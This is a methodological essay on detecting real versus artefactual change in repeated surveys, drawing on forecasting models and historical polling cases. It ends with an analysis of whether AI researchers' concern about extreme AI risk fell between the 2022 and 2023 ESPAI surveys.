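Analysts usually replace zeros with a small number, and the result depends heavily on which one. For example, if five experts answer 0, 1, 5, 10 and 50%, averaging their log-odds and converting back gives 4.7% when the zero is replaced with 0.5%, 2.2% with 0.01%, and 0.9% with 0.0001%. The answers don't show which replacement is right, because a person who types 0 may mean "impossible", "below 1%" or "I reject the question".

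Log-odds also give great weight to very small probabilities, which is justified only if respondents mean them. The public's estimates of extinction risk fell by a factor of several hundred thousand when a survey switched to a 1-in-X format with examples. On a log-odds scale, a change in how people express small probabilities could therefore be much larger than any change in what they believe.

### Ordered categories

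An analyst can avoid deciding how far 0 is from 1% by sorting the answers into ordered categories and fitting the graded response model. A respondent's answer falls into category r when

τᵣ ≤ λθ + ε < τᵣ₊₁

Here θ is her concern, λ is the loading, ε is the error, and the τs (tau) are the thresholds, which the model estimates. Zero is the lowest category.

Category boundaries should lie between the numbers respondents give most often. Sensible categories for extinction risk might be 0, above 0 to 3%, above 3 to 7%, above 7 to 15%, above 15 to 35%, and anything higher. Answers of 9% and 10% would then fall in the same category, whereas the 10% cut-off separates them. Six categories give five thresholds per question, which is enough to test whether the thresholds have shifted.

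Grouping answers into categories loses information, since 16% and 34% become the same answer. Finer rounding can still move people between categories, as when the researcher who believes the probability is 6% switches from answering 10% to answering 5%. That change would appear as a shift in thresholds, which the tests would not detect if it affected all the questions in proportion to their loadings.

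### Beta models with extra zeros

Beta models keep the percentages as they are. The beta distribution covers the numbers between 0 and 1 and can lean strongly to one side, as answers about extinction do. It excludes 0 and 1 themselves, so a zero-inflated version adds a separate probability π of answering exactly 0:

P(y = 0) = π, with log-odds(π) = c − dθ

if y > 0: y ~ Beta(μφ, (1 − μ)φ), with log-odds(μ) = ν + λθ

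Here μ is the average answer among people who do not answer 0, and φ (phi) measures how closely their answers cluster around that average. The intercept ν and the loading λ have the same roles as in a factor model, but on the log-odds scale. The first line describes the zeros, and d measures how much less likely a zero becomes as concern rises. If d is 0, the zeros carry no information about concern.

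The model can distinguish between two changes that produce the same average. Suppose 10% of respondents answer 0 in the first wave and the others average 12%, for an overall mean of 10.8%. In the next wave the mean could fall to 9.0% because 25% now answer 0 and the rest still average 12%, or because 10% still answer 0 and the rest average 10%. The first pattern might come from researchers who have begun to dismiss the question, and the second from a modest fall in worry across the group.

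Invariance becomes more demanding, however, because c, d, ν, λ and φ all have to stay the same for every question. If a survey includes answers of 100%, the model needs another component for them. The beta curve is also smooth, so it cannot reproduce the clusters of answers at 5%, 10% and 50%.

Kleinjans and Van Soest accounted for the clusters in 2014 by assuming that people round to the nearest 1, 5, 10, 25 or 50, each with some probability. An answer of 7 must come from someone who rounds to the nearest 1, whereas an answer of 100 may mean only "above 95". This describes the data more realistically, but the five kinds of rounding are difficult to build into an item response model.

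### Merkle and colleagues' model of forecasts

The most developed item response model for probabilities comes from geopolitical forecasting. *Item Response Models of Probability Judgments* (Merkle, Steyvers and colleagues, 2016) uses data from the team that won a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. Between September 2011 and April 2013, 1,593 volunteers forecast the answers to 199 questions and could update their forecasts as often as they liked. The analysis covers 241 people who answered nearly all of 133 questions with two possible outcomes.

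Each observation is the probability that a person gave to the outcome that actually occurred, so a higher number is always better. The model converts it to a probit, which works much like log-odds and turns 50% into 0, 90% into 1.28 and 99% into 2.33. For person i and question j, the model is:

y*ᵢⱼ = b₀ⱼ + (b₁ⱼ − b₀ⱼ) exp(−b₂tᵢⱼ) + λⱼθᵢ + eᵢⱼ

The latent variable θ is forecasting skill, and λ measures how strongly a question separates good forecasters from poor ones. The time t is the number of days left until the question resolves. On the final day, the exponential term equals 1 and the question's easiness is b₁. Far in advance, the term is close to 0 and easiness is close to b₀. The parameter b₂, which is the same for all questions, sets how fast easiness moves from b₀ to b₁.

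Suppose an invented question has b₀ = −0.2, b₁ = 1.2 and b₂ = 0.03. A forecaster of average skill typically assigns the correct outcome a probability of 47% with 80 days to go, 80% with 10 days to go and 88% on the last day. If λ is 0.5, someone one standard deviation more skilled assigns it 91% with 10 days to go. The model can therefore compare a person who forecast early with one who waited, without penalising the early forecaster for the harder task.

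Merkle and colleagues removed 30% of the forecasts, fitted the model to the rest and predicted the missing ones. The model explained about 43% of the variation in the missing forecasts, compared with about 15% for a model with only question effects and 5% for one with only differences between people. All but one of the 133 questions became easier as their resolution approached. Skill estimated from ten forecasts correlated at 0.73 with skill estimated from other questions. For the Brier score, the average squared error of the forecasts, the correlation was 0.48. Each measure was compared with its own later value, so this tests consistency more than accuracy.

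People answered 0, 50 and 100% more often than the model predicted, and the model fitted confident wrong forecasts badly. Merkle and colleagues therefore tried an ordered version with five categories: 0%, 1 to 49%, 50%, 51 to 99%, and 100%. Its skill estimates correlated at 0.87 with the original ones, so the coarser data were nearly enough to rank forecasters.

These categories would not work for AI risk because 1% and 40% would become the same answer. Bo, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *An IRT forecasting model*, rounded forecasts to six evenly spaced values from 0 to 100%, which would turn ESPAI's median of 5% into 0. Their main objection to the earlier model was that its skill estimate did not match the Brier score that forecasters had been told to minimise. Their own estimates did match it, and they better predicted the forecasters' Brier scores the following year.

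Methods of this kind can overturn a published comparison. *Rethinking the Role of Teams and Training in Geopolitical Forecasting* applied item response models to the first two years of the same tournament. The reported benefits of teamwork and probability training shrank, disappeared or, in some cases, reversed once the models controlled for other differences in how people participated.

Transferring the model to AI risk requires two changes. First, θ has to represent concern instead of skill, and the analyst has to enter each probability as it stands, because nobody can score a forecast of extinction against the outcome. Second, to measure changing beliefs, the model has to keep the questions stable and let each person's level of concern change. Merkle and colleagues did the reverse, giving each person one fixed level of skill and attributing all change over time to the questions. If all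 the questions change together, the analyst can't tell from the data which arrangement is right.

Some of the change in answers over time comes from the question itself, because a fixed deadline gets closer. Panellists who think an event has a constant 2% chance of happening each year should give it a 9.6% chance over five years and 7.8% over four. If they are asked in 2025 and again in 2026 whether the event will happen by 2030, their answer should fall by nearly two points even without any news. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel often asks about fixed dates, so a model for it would need a term for the time remaining.

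### Mean, median and the share at 10% or more

Survey organisers rarely fit any of these models. They publish a mean, a median or the share of respondents above a cut-off, and the same change can look different depending on which they use. In this invented panel, five experts estimate the risk of catastrophe twice.

| | A | B | C | D | E | Mean | Median | Share at 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
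| Wave 1 | 1% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 15.6% | 5% | 40% |
| Wave 2 | 2% | 4% | 7% | 8% | 40% | 12.2% | 7% | 20% |

The mean fell by 3.4 points and the share of worried experts halved, but the median rose. Three experts became more worried and two became less worried. The mean mostly reflects E's answer, which fell by 20 points, and the share halved only because D moved from 10% to 8%. The average of the log-odds, converted back to a probability, rose from 6.6% in the first wave to 7.6% in the second, because a rise from 1% to 2% counts for almost as much on that scale as a fall from 60% to 40%.

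This disagreement also arises in a factor model. If these experts answered several questions in the same way, concern would appear to fall in a model of the raw percentages and rise in a model of the log-odds. Both models could pass every test of invariance. The analyst therefore has to choose the scale before seeing the results and explain why it suits the claim. The mean of the percentages is the natural choice for an argument about expected harm, and the median for a claim about what the typical expert thinks.

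### How processing moves ESPAI's headline date

Forecasts of dates require more processing, because an analyst must fit a curve to each respondent's three answers before averaging. Grace and colleagues use gamma curves, which have two adjustable parameters, and report when the average probability reaches 50%.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers, combining the questions on HLMI and full automation of labour, taking the median respondent's probability for each year instead of the mean, and replacing the gamma curves with flexible ones that pass through all three points.

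| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Adamczewski, both questions combined | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

The same survey therefore gives a headline date of 2047 or 2073, depending on the analysis. The reanalysis moves the 20% and 50% dates later and the 80% date earlier, so it also makes expert opinion look more concentrated.

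The curves contributed almost nothing to this, even though the gamma curves fit some individuals very badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted probability was 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that the original fitting method produces extremely poor fits for more than 15% of the answers, but most fits are acceptable, and the aggregate hardly changes with a different curve or fitting method.

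Combining the two questions had a large effect, since the published date for full automation was 2116. Adamczewski argues for a single figure because readers will pick one number anyway. Of seven articles that cited either forecast from the 2023 survey, six gave only the earlier HLMI date. The case for merging is weaker in studies of change, because the gap between the two forecasts has varied from wave to wave and a combined figure would not show which one had changed.

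The choice between mean and median also matters, because experts disagree so much. For early years, most respondents give low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pulls the mean above the median. For late years the pattern reverses. When asked about full automation by 2080, one large group answers near 0% and another near 100%, so the mean falls between them, where there are few answers. Adamczewski prefers the median, but with very low confidence that it is an improvement. Averaging the log-odds was possible only after limiting extreme probabilities, since many individual curves reach 0 or 1. The ordinary mean turned out to match the log-odds average when every probability below 10% is raised to 10% and every one above 90% is lowered to 90%.

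Comparing waves still requires fitted curves. In the fixed-years format, the questions about HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years referred to 2032, 2042 and 2062 in the 2022 wave, and to dates one year later in the 2023 wave. A fitted curve lets the analyst read off the probability for the same calendar year in both waves.

Comparing survey waves that were analyzed differently can produce a false trend. The published HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, but comparing the published 2022 date of 2060 with Adamczewski's 2023 figure of 2073 would suggest a move 13 years later. The different analysis would cause that reversal, not a change in the respondents or their answers. AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's open-source code for future waves, so dates from later surveys can be compared with earlier ones only if all of them were produced with the same settings.

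## Which shifts in public opinion turned out to be artefacts?

Pollsters and political scientists have been repeating survey questions since the 1940s, so they have had longer than the organisers of AI surveys to find out which reported shifts were real. Some of the best-known shifts came largely from changes in the questionnaire or in the mix of respondents. Others held up when checked, or changed in size but not in direction.

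### Did American voters become more ideological?

In the 1950s, political scientists at the University of Michigan found that few Americans held political views that fitted together. Someone's support for government-guaranteed jobs, for example, was a poor guide to their opinions on other issues. In 1974 Norman Nie and Kristi Andersen reported that answers on different issues had abruptly become much more strongly correlated between 1960 and 1964, and had stayed that way. *The Changing American Voter*, a 1976 book by Nie, Sidney Verba and John Petrocik, made the finding famous. The unusually ideological presidential election of 1964 was an obvious explanation.

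The Michigan researchers had also changed their questions in 1964. Until 1960, interviewers read out a statement, for example that the government ought to see to it that everybody who wants to work can find a job, and asked whether the respondent agreed. From 1964, they described two opposing positions and asked which one the respondent favoured. In the 1970s they moved to seven-point scales. Opinion seemed to change between 1960 and 1964, when the format first changed, so we can't tell from the original data how much of the shift came from the new format.

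A change of format can alter a correlation because random error in answers weakens it:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of item 1 × reliability of item 2)

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that comes from the attitude rather than from error. If attitudes on two issues correlate at 0.6 and both questions have a reliability of 0.3, the answers correlate at 0.18. If better questions raise the reliability to 0.6, the answers correlate at 0.36. Consistency appears to double, although people's attitudes have not become more connected. Agree-disagree questions plausibly have low reliability, because some people agree with almost any statement. In factor-model terms, the loadings changed relative to the error, so comparing correlations between the two periods was not valid.

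In 1978, John Sullivan, James Piereson and George Marcus tested whether new survey questions explained the reported rise in the consistency of political attitudes. They gave the older and newer questions to different respondents in the Twin Cities of Minnesota during the same period. In *Ideological Constraint in the Mass Public*, they concluded that consistency had probably not increased very much, and that the new questions accounted for the reported change. A group at the University of Cincinnati independently suspected the same thing. In the memo *Conference on Issue Voting* (1977), Bishop, Bennett and colleagues told the overseers of the national election surveys about their analyses of how changes in wording and format had affected the trends. The group also put the 1950s questions to a national sample, and *Effects of Question Wording and Format on Political Attitude Consistency* (1978)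 describes an experiment on the same hypothesis.

Nie and James Rabjohn defended the original finding in a 1979 article. The disagreement is partly about what an experiment from the 1970s can prove about 1960, since it shows only how question format affected answers in the 1970s. Concluding that nothing changed between 1960 and 1964 requires assuming that the new questions would also have produced strong correlations in 1960. They might not have if voters' opinions really were more loosely connected then.

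The critics' better evidence comes from surveys that repeated the old questions in the 1970s. The answers should have shown the new consistency if it existed, but the critics found little sign of it. A defender can still reply that agree-disagree questions were too crude to detect it. The critics have the stronger case, but the Michigan researchers could easily have settled the matter by giving half of their 1964 sample the old questions.

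### Communist reporters in 1948 and 1980

In 1948 Herbert Hyman and Paul Sheatsley asked Americans whether the United States should let Communist reporters from other countries come in and send back the news as they saw it. They also asked whether a Communist country like Russia should let in American reporters on the same terms. A random half of the respondents heard the question about Communist reporters first, and the other half heard it second. Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated the experiment in 1980. The table shows the share who answered yes.

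| Question | Position | 1948 | 1980 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let Communist reporters in | Asked first | 37% | 55% | +18 |
| Let Communist reporters in | Asked second | 73% | 75% | +2 |
| Let American reporters in | Asked first | 90% | 82% | −8 |
| Let American reporters in | Asked second | 66% | 64% | −2 |

The usual explanation is a norm of even-handedness. People who have just said that Russia should admit American reporters find it awkward to refuse Russian ones, and people who have just refused Communist reporters are less inclined to demand access for Americans.

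If two polling firms had each kept their wording and question order fixed for 32 years, the firm that always asked about Communist reporters first would have found that acceptance of them rose by half, from 37% to 55%. The firm that always asked about American reporters first would have found almost no change, from 73% to 75%. A firm that switched from the first order to the second would have found a rise of 38 points, and one that switched the other way would have found a fall of 18 points.

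The last two results are clearly artefacts, but the first two firms followed good practice and still disagree. Question order changed responses about Communist reporters by about 37 points in 1948 and about 20 points in 1980, so the distortion was not constant and did not cancel out.

Both firms may have measured a real attitude. When people answered the question about Communist reporters on its own, they expressed their feelings about Communists, which were more hostile in 1948. When the question came second, they mostly applied the norm, which had changed little. The 18-point rise is therefore the better measure of how attitudes to Communist reporters changed. Keeping the question order fixed prevents changes in order from distorting a trend, but it doesn't show the organisers which of the two attitudes they are tracking.

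### "Welfare" and "assistance to the poor"

The General Social Survey, a survey of American adults, has asked since 1973 whether the country spends too much, too little or about the right amount on a list of problems. Since 1984 it has given random parts of the sample a second set of wordings, so one group judges spending on "welfare" and another judges spending on "assistance to the poor".

*Wording Effects on the National Spending Priority Items across Time, 1984-2004* (Smith 2006) reports that the share answering "too little" was on average 43.7 points lower when the question said "welfare" than with the alternative wording, based on about 29,300 respondents in 15 surveys. The gap ranged from 38 to 47 points in individual years, and Smith found no statistically significant change in it over time, so either wording should show about the same trend.

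*Trends in National Spending Priorities, 1973-2018* (Smith and Son, 2019) gives both series up to 2018, which allows a closer comparison. Its net score is the percentage answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much". These are the scores for six of the years.

| Year | Welfare | Assistance to the poor | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | −15.4 | +51.9 | 67.3 |
| 1985 | −27.5 | +55.9 | 83.4 |
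| 1991 | −15.3 | +57.2 | 72.5 |
| 1994 | −49.3 | +43.8 | 93.1 |
| 1996 | −42.8 | +36.5 | 79.3 |
| 2018 | −15.3 | +66.0 | 81.3 |

Both series fall in the early 1990s, recover by the 2000s, dip again after the 2008 recession and rise towards 2018, but the size of the changes differs. Between 1991 and 1994, the net score fell by 34 points for welfare and by 13 for assistance to the poor. Each survey put each wording to about a thousand people on average, so a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance. Between 1994 and 1996, the two scores moved in opposite directions.

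The gap that Smith found to be stable was in the "too little" answers, but much of the extra movement was in the "too much" answers. From 1991 to 1994, the share answering "too much" rose from 39% to 62% for welfare and from 9% to 16% for assistance to the poor. Part of this difference arises because a share that starts near 10% tends to move by fewer points than one that starts near 40%. But the odds of answering "too much" also rose more for welfare, by a factor of 2.6 compared with 1.8. Politicians were attacking the welfare system in those years, and a respondent could turn against the programme without turning against the poor.

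The trend also depends on the starting year. From 1984 to 2018, support for spending on welfare appears unchanged, while support for assisting the poor rises by 14 points. Starting in 1985, the rises are 12 and 10 points, which makes the two wordings look almost interchangeable. In 1984 the organisers split the sample three ways, leaving fewer respondents than usual for each wording, so a trend should not rest on that year.

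The same survey has a cleaner example of a stable gap between two wordings. Between 2014 and 2018, the net score for "improving the condition of blacks" rose from +17.4 to +49.7, and the one for "assistance to blacks" rose from +3.6 to +35.5. The levels differ by about 14 points in both years, so the two wordings show nearly the same gain, 32.3 and 31.9 points.

For eight of the eleven pairs of wordings that Smith examined, the effect of wording did not change significantly over time, and two of them, on space and defence, showed no significant wording effect at all. In one of the three exceptions, "halting the rising crime rate" always attracted more support than "law enforcement", but the advantage shrank from 13 points in 1984 to 5 in 2004. Smith suggests that people noticed crime was falling, which made the first wording false. Alternatively, "law enforcement" may have come to sound better,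 and he had no easy way of testing either idea. In another exception, the lead of "dealing with drug addiction" over "drug rehabilitation" was 16.5 points in 1984 and vanished in 1990 and 1991.

Designers of AI surveys should worry most about the crime item. Its wording contained a claim about the world and was not updated when the world changed. A question that presents an AI capability as hypothetical runs the same risk once systems acquire that capability.

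Other replications also point to stability. *Replication of Two GSS Question Form Effect Experiments* (Schuman and Scott, 1988) compared two experiments from 1974 with their repetition in 1982. One tested the effect of offering a "don't know" option, and the other tested the tendency to agree with statements. The effects generally recurred and did not interact with time.

Small changes in a phrase can remove a wording effect, however. In June 2024, YouGov asked half of its respondents about government "welfare" and the other half the same questions about government "assistance", and found no significant difference. These questions were about recipients and programmes, not spending, and they left out the words "to the poor". Either difference could explain the result, so the well-known 44-point gap was found for one pair of phrases in one question and not for the word "welfare" in general.

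### Trust in government

In the cases so far, researchers had two versions of a question to compare, but for trust in government they have only one, which has hardly changed. Since 1964 the American National Election Studies, the successor to the Michigan surveys, have asked how often people trust the government in Washington to do what is right, how much tax money it wastes, whether a few big interests run it, and how many of the people running it are crooked. About three quarters of Americans trusted it always or most of the time in 1964, about a fifth in 1994, more than half in 2002 and about 30% in 2008.

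In *Trust in American Government* (2014), Poznyak, Meuleman and colleagues examined whether survey answers about political trust are comparable over time. They treated the surveys from 1964 to 2008 as separate groups and applied a factor model for ordered categories. They chose this series because researchers had used it for half a century to follow political trust, assuming that respondents understood the questions in the same way throughout.

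The items limit what such a test can detect. Three of them offer three main answers, but the one about big interests offers only two, too few to test its threshold without further assumptions. If Americans became more willing to criticize politicians without trusting them less, all four items could shift together, and the change would look like a loss of trust.

Drift could hardly explain the whole decline after 1964, though. If people's underlying tendency to trust follows a bell curve, the threshold for giving a trusting answer would have to move by 1.5 standard deviations to produce a fall from 76% to 21% with no change in trust. That is at least four times the shift at which the Educational Testing Service classes an item's drift as large. Drift is a more plausible explanation for the rises and falls of ten or fifteen points that commentators also try to explain.

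The jump by 2002 followed the attacks of September 2001 and was too fast to come from a slow change in language. But respondents may have been thinking of national security when they judged whether the government did what was right, whereas a few years earlier they may have been thinking of domestic policy. That would be gamma change caused by the news.

### The narcissism epidemic

From the late 2000s, the psychologists Jean Twenge and Keith Campbell and their colleagues argued that American students were becoming more narcissistic with each generation. Much of the evidence was rising scores on the Narcissistic Personality Inventory, in which people read 40 pairs of statements and choose the one in each pair that is closer to their own feelings. One pair is "I am no better or no worse than most people" and "I think I am a special person". Other psychologists disputed the rise, but nobody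 had checked whether students in different decades understood the statements the same way.

Wetzel, Brown and colleagues (2017), in *The Narcissism Epidemic Is Dead; Long Live the Narcissism Epidemic*, compared 1,166 students from the 1990s, 33,647 from the 2000s and 25,412 from 2010 to 2015. Interviewers in 1992 had used only 32 of the 40 pairs of statements, so the analysis used those 32 throughout.

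The researchers began with a model in which every item worked identically in all three cohorts, then looked for the parameter that would most improve the fit if allowed to vary between cohorts. Because the sample was so large, they let a parameter vary only if its drift was at least moderate by the standards of the Educational Testing Service. They refitted the model and repeated the search until no such drift remained. The table shows the change in average narcissism from the 1990s to the 2010s, in standard deviations, with and without this correction.

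| Scale | Every item held equal | Drifting items released |
|---|---|---|
| Overall narcissism | −0.25 | −0.27 |
| Leadership | −0.30 | −0.20 |
| Vanity | −0.09 | −0.16 |
| Entitlement | −0.27 | −0.28 |

Correcting for item drift barely changed the overall trend in narcissism. Only four of the 32 items had drifted on the overall scale, and their effects on the total score almost cancelled out. The effects cancelled out less on the subscales. At the same level of narcissism, students in the 1990s were more likely to call themselves special and to say that they liked having authority over people. Both items count towards leadership, so the uncorrected 1990s average was too high and the decline in leadership looked 50% larger than it was. On three vanity items, such as the one about liking to display one's body, 1990s students were less likely to choose the narcissistic statement, so the decline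 in vanity looked smaller than it was.

The correction mattered more in some groups. Among students who were not Asian American, it reduced the estimated fall in vanity from 0.29 standard deviations to 0.08, which is not distinguishable from zero, so the uncorrected figure was an artefact. Among Asian American students, the estimated rise in vanity was 0.18 before the correction and 0.21 after it.

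Narcissism declined even in the uncorrected model and in the plain average scores, so the paper doesn't support the interpretation, sometimes drawn from it, that measurement error had created the apparent epidemic. The claim of an epidemic failed because a large dataset contained no rise in narcissism. The invariance test added confidence that drifting items were not hiding one.

Wetzel and colleagues raise another objection to the decline itself. All the 1990s students attended the University of California, Berkeley, and all the later ones attended the University of California, Davis, or the University of Illinois. Davis students scored 0.29 standard deviations lower than Illinois students, about as much as the whole decline between cohorts. Almost all the drift was also between the 1990s cohort and the other two, so the tests may have detected a difference between Berkeley and the other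 campuses rather than a change over time.

Some evidence avoids this problem. Scores at Davis alone fell between 2002 and 2015, both overall and on all three subscales. At Illinois, where the samples were smaller and covered only 2009 to 2012, scores did not change significantly. Compared with 1992, an analysis by single years found no significant difference in overall narcissism in any year up to 2013, and declines of 0.17 and 0.15 in the last two years. That analysis had to release 16 parameters instead of four, and Wetzel and colleagues caution against comparing its results directly with the cohort figures. A small decline is likely, but its size depends on the students compared and the items allowed to drift.

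### The swing after the first 2012 debate

In mid-September 2012, Barack Obama led Mitt Romney by about four points in the average of US presidential election polls. After the first debate on 3 October, which most commentators thought Obama had lost, Romney led in nine of the next twelve polls. Journalists and political professionals concluded that voters had changed sides.

*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) examines what else changed in the same polls. The Pew Research Center found Obama leading Romney by 51% to 42% in September 2012 and tied with him at 46% in October. Over the same period, the share of respondents who remembered voting for Obama in 2008 fell from 47% to 42%, while the share who remembered voting for his opponent that year, John McCain, rose from 32% to 37%. Nobody's 2008 vote could have changed in those three weeks. Romney's four-point gain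 was close to the five-point rise in remembered McCain votes.

The shift in Pew's polls after the debate could mean that Obama's supporters had become less willing to talk to pollsters, so the samples contained more Republicans. It could also mean that the debate changed people's memories and party loyalties along with their voting plans. Pew interviewed different people each time, so its data can't distinguish the two explanations.

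Gelman and colleagues had an unusual panel. In the 45 days before the election, 345,858 users of Microsoft's Xbox console answered a short daily poll at least once, giving about 750,000 interviews in total. At the first interview, respondents gave their age, sex, education, state, party, ideology and 2008 vote. The study used the 83,283 people who had taken part before the debate. They were far from typical, since 93% were men and two thirds were under 30.

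To correct for this, the researchers used multilevel regression and post-stratification. They divided the electorate into 6,528 cells by sex, race, age, education and state, and estimated support for Obama in each cell from that day's answers. Many cells had few or no respondents, so the regression also used answers from similar cells. They then averaged the cells, weighting each by its share of voters in the 2008 exit poll. For example, suppose Democrats and Republicans each make up half of the electorate, and 90% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans back Obama. A sample of 47% Democrats and 53% Republicans would show 47.6% support for him, and weighting the two groups equally would restore the correct 50%.

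When the Xbox panel was adjusted using demographic cells alone, support for Obama fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much as it did in the media polls. Adding party, ideology and 2008 vote raised the number of cells to 176,256 and reduced the drop to between two and three points. Obama kept his lead throughout the campaign in these adjusted estimates. For about two weeks after the debate, Democrats were less likely to answer the poll than Republicans of the same age, sex, race, education and state.

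Individual answers show the same thing. Among panellists who responded in both the week before and the week after the debate, an estimated 3% changed their preference, most often from Obama to undecided or a minor candidate. Only 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% the other way.

The Xbox result depends on a model and a strange sample, so Gelman and colleagues compared it with a panel of 3,666 people run by the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. RAND paid two dollars per interview and got answers from about 80% of members, whereas Pew reported a typical response rate of under 10%. After the debate, Obama's share of support for the two main candidates fell to a low of 51% in the RAND panel, while in Pew's polling it fell from 55% to 48%.

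One objection is that Democrats who won't answer a poll may also not vote, so the swing could have predicted a real change in votes. Gelman and colleagues reply that the shortage of Democrats was brief, since by the third debate Democrats were answering as often as before the first. A small real shift remains after the correction, concentrated among independents, moderates and people who had not voted in 2008.

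Pollsters rarely weight by party because a voter can change party and candidate at the same time. If everyone's stated party always matched their current choice of candidate, weighting by party would hide every change in support. The Xbox researchers avoided this by weighting on answers that people had given before the debate. They also tried weighting on party in 327,432 first-time interviews, where people reported their party and voting plans together, and got similar results. That worked because party loyalty changes slowly in the United States.

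An expert survey would need a comparable characteristic, one that is closely related to worry about AI but doesn't change with it. Organisers usually record career stage, country and publication venue. In the Xbox panel, adjusting for the equivalent facts about voters left the whole six-point swing in place.

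## Did AI researchers become less worried between 2022 and 2023?

AI researchers probably did not become much less worried. The evidence for a fall in worry comes from a single ESPAI question, on which the mean probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave that outcome at least a 10% chance fell from 48% to 38%, but the median stayed at 5%. Answers to the survey's other questions about danger from AI hardly changed.

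### How large was the fall?

Chance is a poor explanation. For random samples of 559 and 2,704 people, the standard error of the difference is:

√(0.48 × 0.52 / 559 + 0.38 × 0.62 / 2,704) = 0.023

The ten-point fall is 4.3 times as large, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 5.5 to 14.5 points.

Rounding near the 10% cut-off can't explain the five-point fall in the mean either. If a tenth of the respondents had answered 5% instead of 10%, the share at or above the cut-off would have fallen by ten points but the mean by only half a point. High answers must therefore have become rarer, lower or both. If people below the cut-off gave about 2% on average, those at or above it averaged about 27% in 2022 and 20% in 2023.

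### Did respondents avoid both extremes?

Respondents divide 100 points among five outcomes, so giving one outcome fewer points means giving others more. The table combines the 2016 and 2022 results from AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) with the results AI Impacts published for 2023.

| Outcome | Mean 2016 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
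| Extremely good | 27% | 24% | 23% | 10% | 10% |
| On balance good | 30% | 26% | 29% | 20% | 25% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 18% | 21% | 15% | 20% |
| On balance bad | 14% | 17% | 18% | 10% | 15% |
| Extremely bad | 9% | 14% | 9% | 5% | 5% |

Both extreme outcomes received fewer points in 2023 than in 2022. That would happen if respondents had become less willing to give extreme answers, whatever they believed. The medians give this some support. They add up to 60 points in 2022 and 75 in 2023, which suggests that respondents spread their points more evenly across the outcomes in 2023.

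However, the mean for extremely good outcomes fell by only one point, which could easily be chance, while the mean for extremely bad outcomes fell by more than a third. If respondents had avoided both extremes to the same degree, the mean for extremely good outcomes should have fallen from 24% to about 15%.

Answers to the survey's multiple-choice questions don't show a general shift away from extreme answers either. The share of respondents choosing either end option fell from 31% to 24% when they rated how hard a central safety problem is. It rose from 27% to 32% when they judged an argument for very rapid technological progress, and hardly changed (35% and 36%) when they said how much priority safety research should get. A change in answering style may have contributed to the fall in worry, but it can't explain the difference between the two ends.

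Gamma change, such as respondents moving a permanent dictatorship from "extremely bad" to "on balance bad", should have added about five points to the milder category, but that category gained only one. Other respondents could have moved points out of it at the same time, but relabelling alone does not explain the averages.

### The other questions about danger

Several other ESPAI questions about AI risk kept the same wording in both waves. One set concerns the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that a highly capable AI may pursue exactly the goal people give it rather than what they want.

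| Question | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean probability of an "extremely bad" impact | 14% | 9% |
| Mean probability that AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 15.7% | 16.2% |
| Mean probability that loss of control over AI causes the same | 20.5% | 19.4% |
| Safety research should get more or much more priority | 68% | 70% |
| Russell's problem is very important or among the most important in the field | 58% | 54% |
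| Concerns about AI risk come largely or almost entirely from misunderstanding | 59% | 55% |

The two extinction questions are the closest comparison. Grace and colleagues report that the medians stayed at 5% and 10%, and that the spread of the middle half of the answers did not change. If the means had fallen in proportion to the "extremely bad" mean, they would have been about 10% and 13%.

The 2022 groups were small (149 and 162 people), so the surveys could have missed a modest change. The average of the two changes, weighted by precision, is a fall of 0.2 points, with a 95% interval from a fall of 3.0 points to a rise of 2.7. A five-point fall is well outside that interval.

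The answer format alone can't explain the 2023 gap between the mean for extinction (16%) and the mean for an "extremely bad" impact (9%). Respondents also divided points among the five outcomes in 2022, when the gap was under two percentage points.

Answers to the remaining questions moved in different directions. Fewer respondents considered Russell's problem among the most important in the field (21% in 2022, 13% in 2023), which fits a fall in worry. But more thought it more valuable to work on than other problems in AI (27%, then 31%), and fewer attributed concerns about AI risk to misunderstanding. Support for safety research stayed level, although respondents judge it "relative to how much it is currently prioritized". Governments and the press gave AI safety much more attention in 2023, so a researcher who gave the same answer in both years may have wanted more effort in the second.

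The answers to the extinction questions are also evidence against beta change, which should have lowered those estimates too. It should also have lowered respondents' probabilities of rapid progress after HLMI, but the medians for those questions were identical in both waves. A real rise in worry could have hidden a recalibration, but only if the two canceled almost exactly.

### Did the questionnaire change?

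The question's premise and five outcome labels are the same in both waves, but its setting differs. The organisers list changes to "the order and flow of the questions" among the differences between 2022 and 2023.

The question about how good or bad HLMI would be is the third of seven parts in the 2022 questionnaire, which AI Impacts published in full. It comes right after a part about an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up its own development. In that part, respondents estimated, for example, how soon after HLMI there would be machines "vastly better than humans at all professions".

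In 2023, only 879 of 2,778 respondents answered a question about an intelligence explosion. About half of the sample instead rated a list of eleven harms before reaching the extinction question. The 2022 respondents therefore came to that question with an intelligence explosion in mind, while many of the 2023 respondents had just been thinking about familiar social problems, which may have made extinction seem more remote.

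This explanation also fits the stable answers to the extinction questions. Those questions come near the end of the survey in both waves, after several other topics, so the lead-in to the "extremely bad" question should affect the answers to them less.

The 2023 data can test part of this explanation, because AI Impacts showed the list of harms to a random half of respondents. If the list caused the whole fall, respondents who did not see it should have stayed at the 2022 figure of 48%, and those who saw it should be at about 28%, bringing the total to 38%. With about 1,350 people in each half, that 20-point gap would be eleven standard errors wide. A smaller gap would show that the list caused only part of the fall, or none of it. The test would not measure the effect of losing the intelligence-explosion lead-in, which affected most respondents. Question order is the most plausible cause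 of the fall, but nobody appears to have published this comparison, so that explanation remains unproven.

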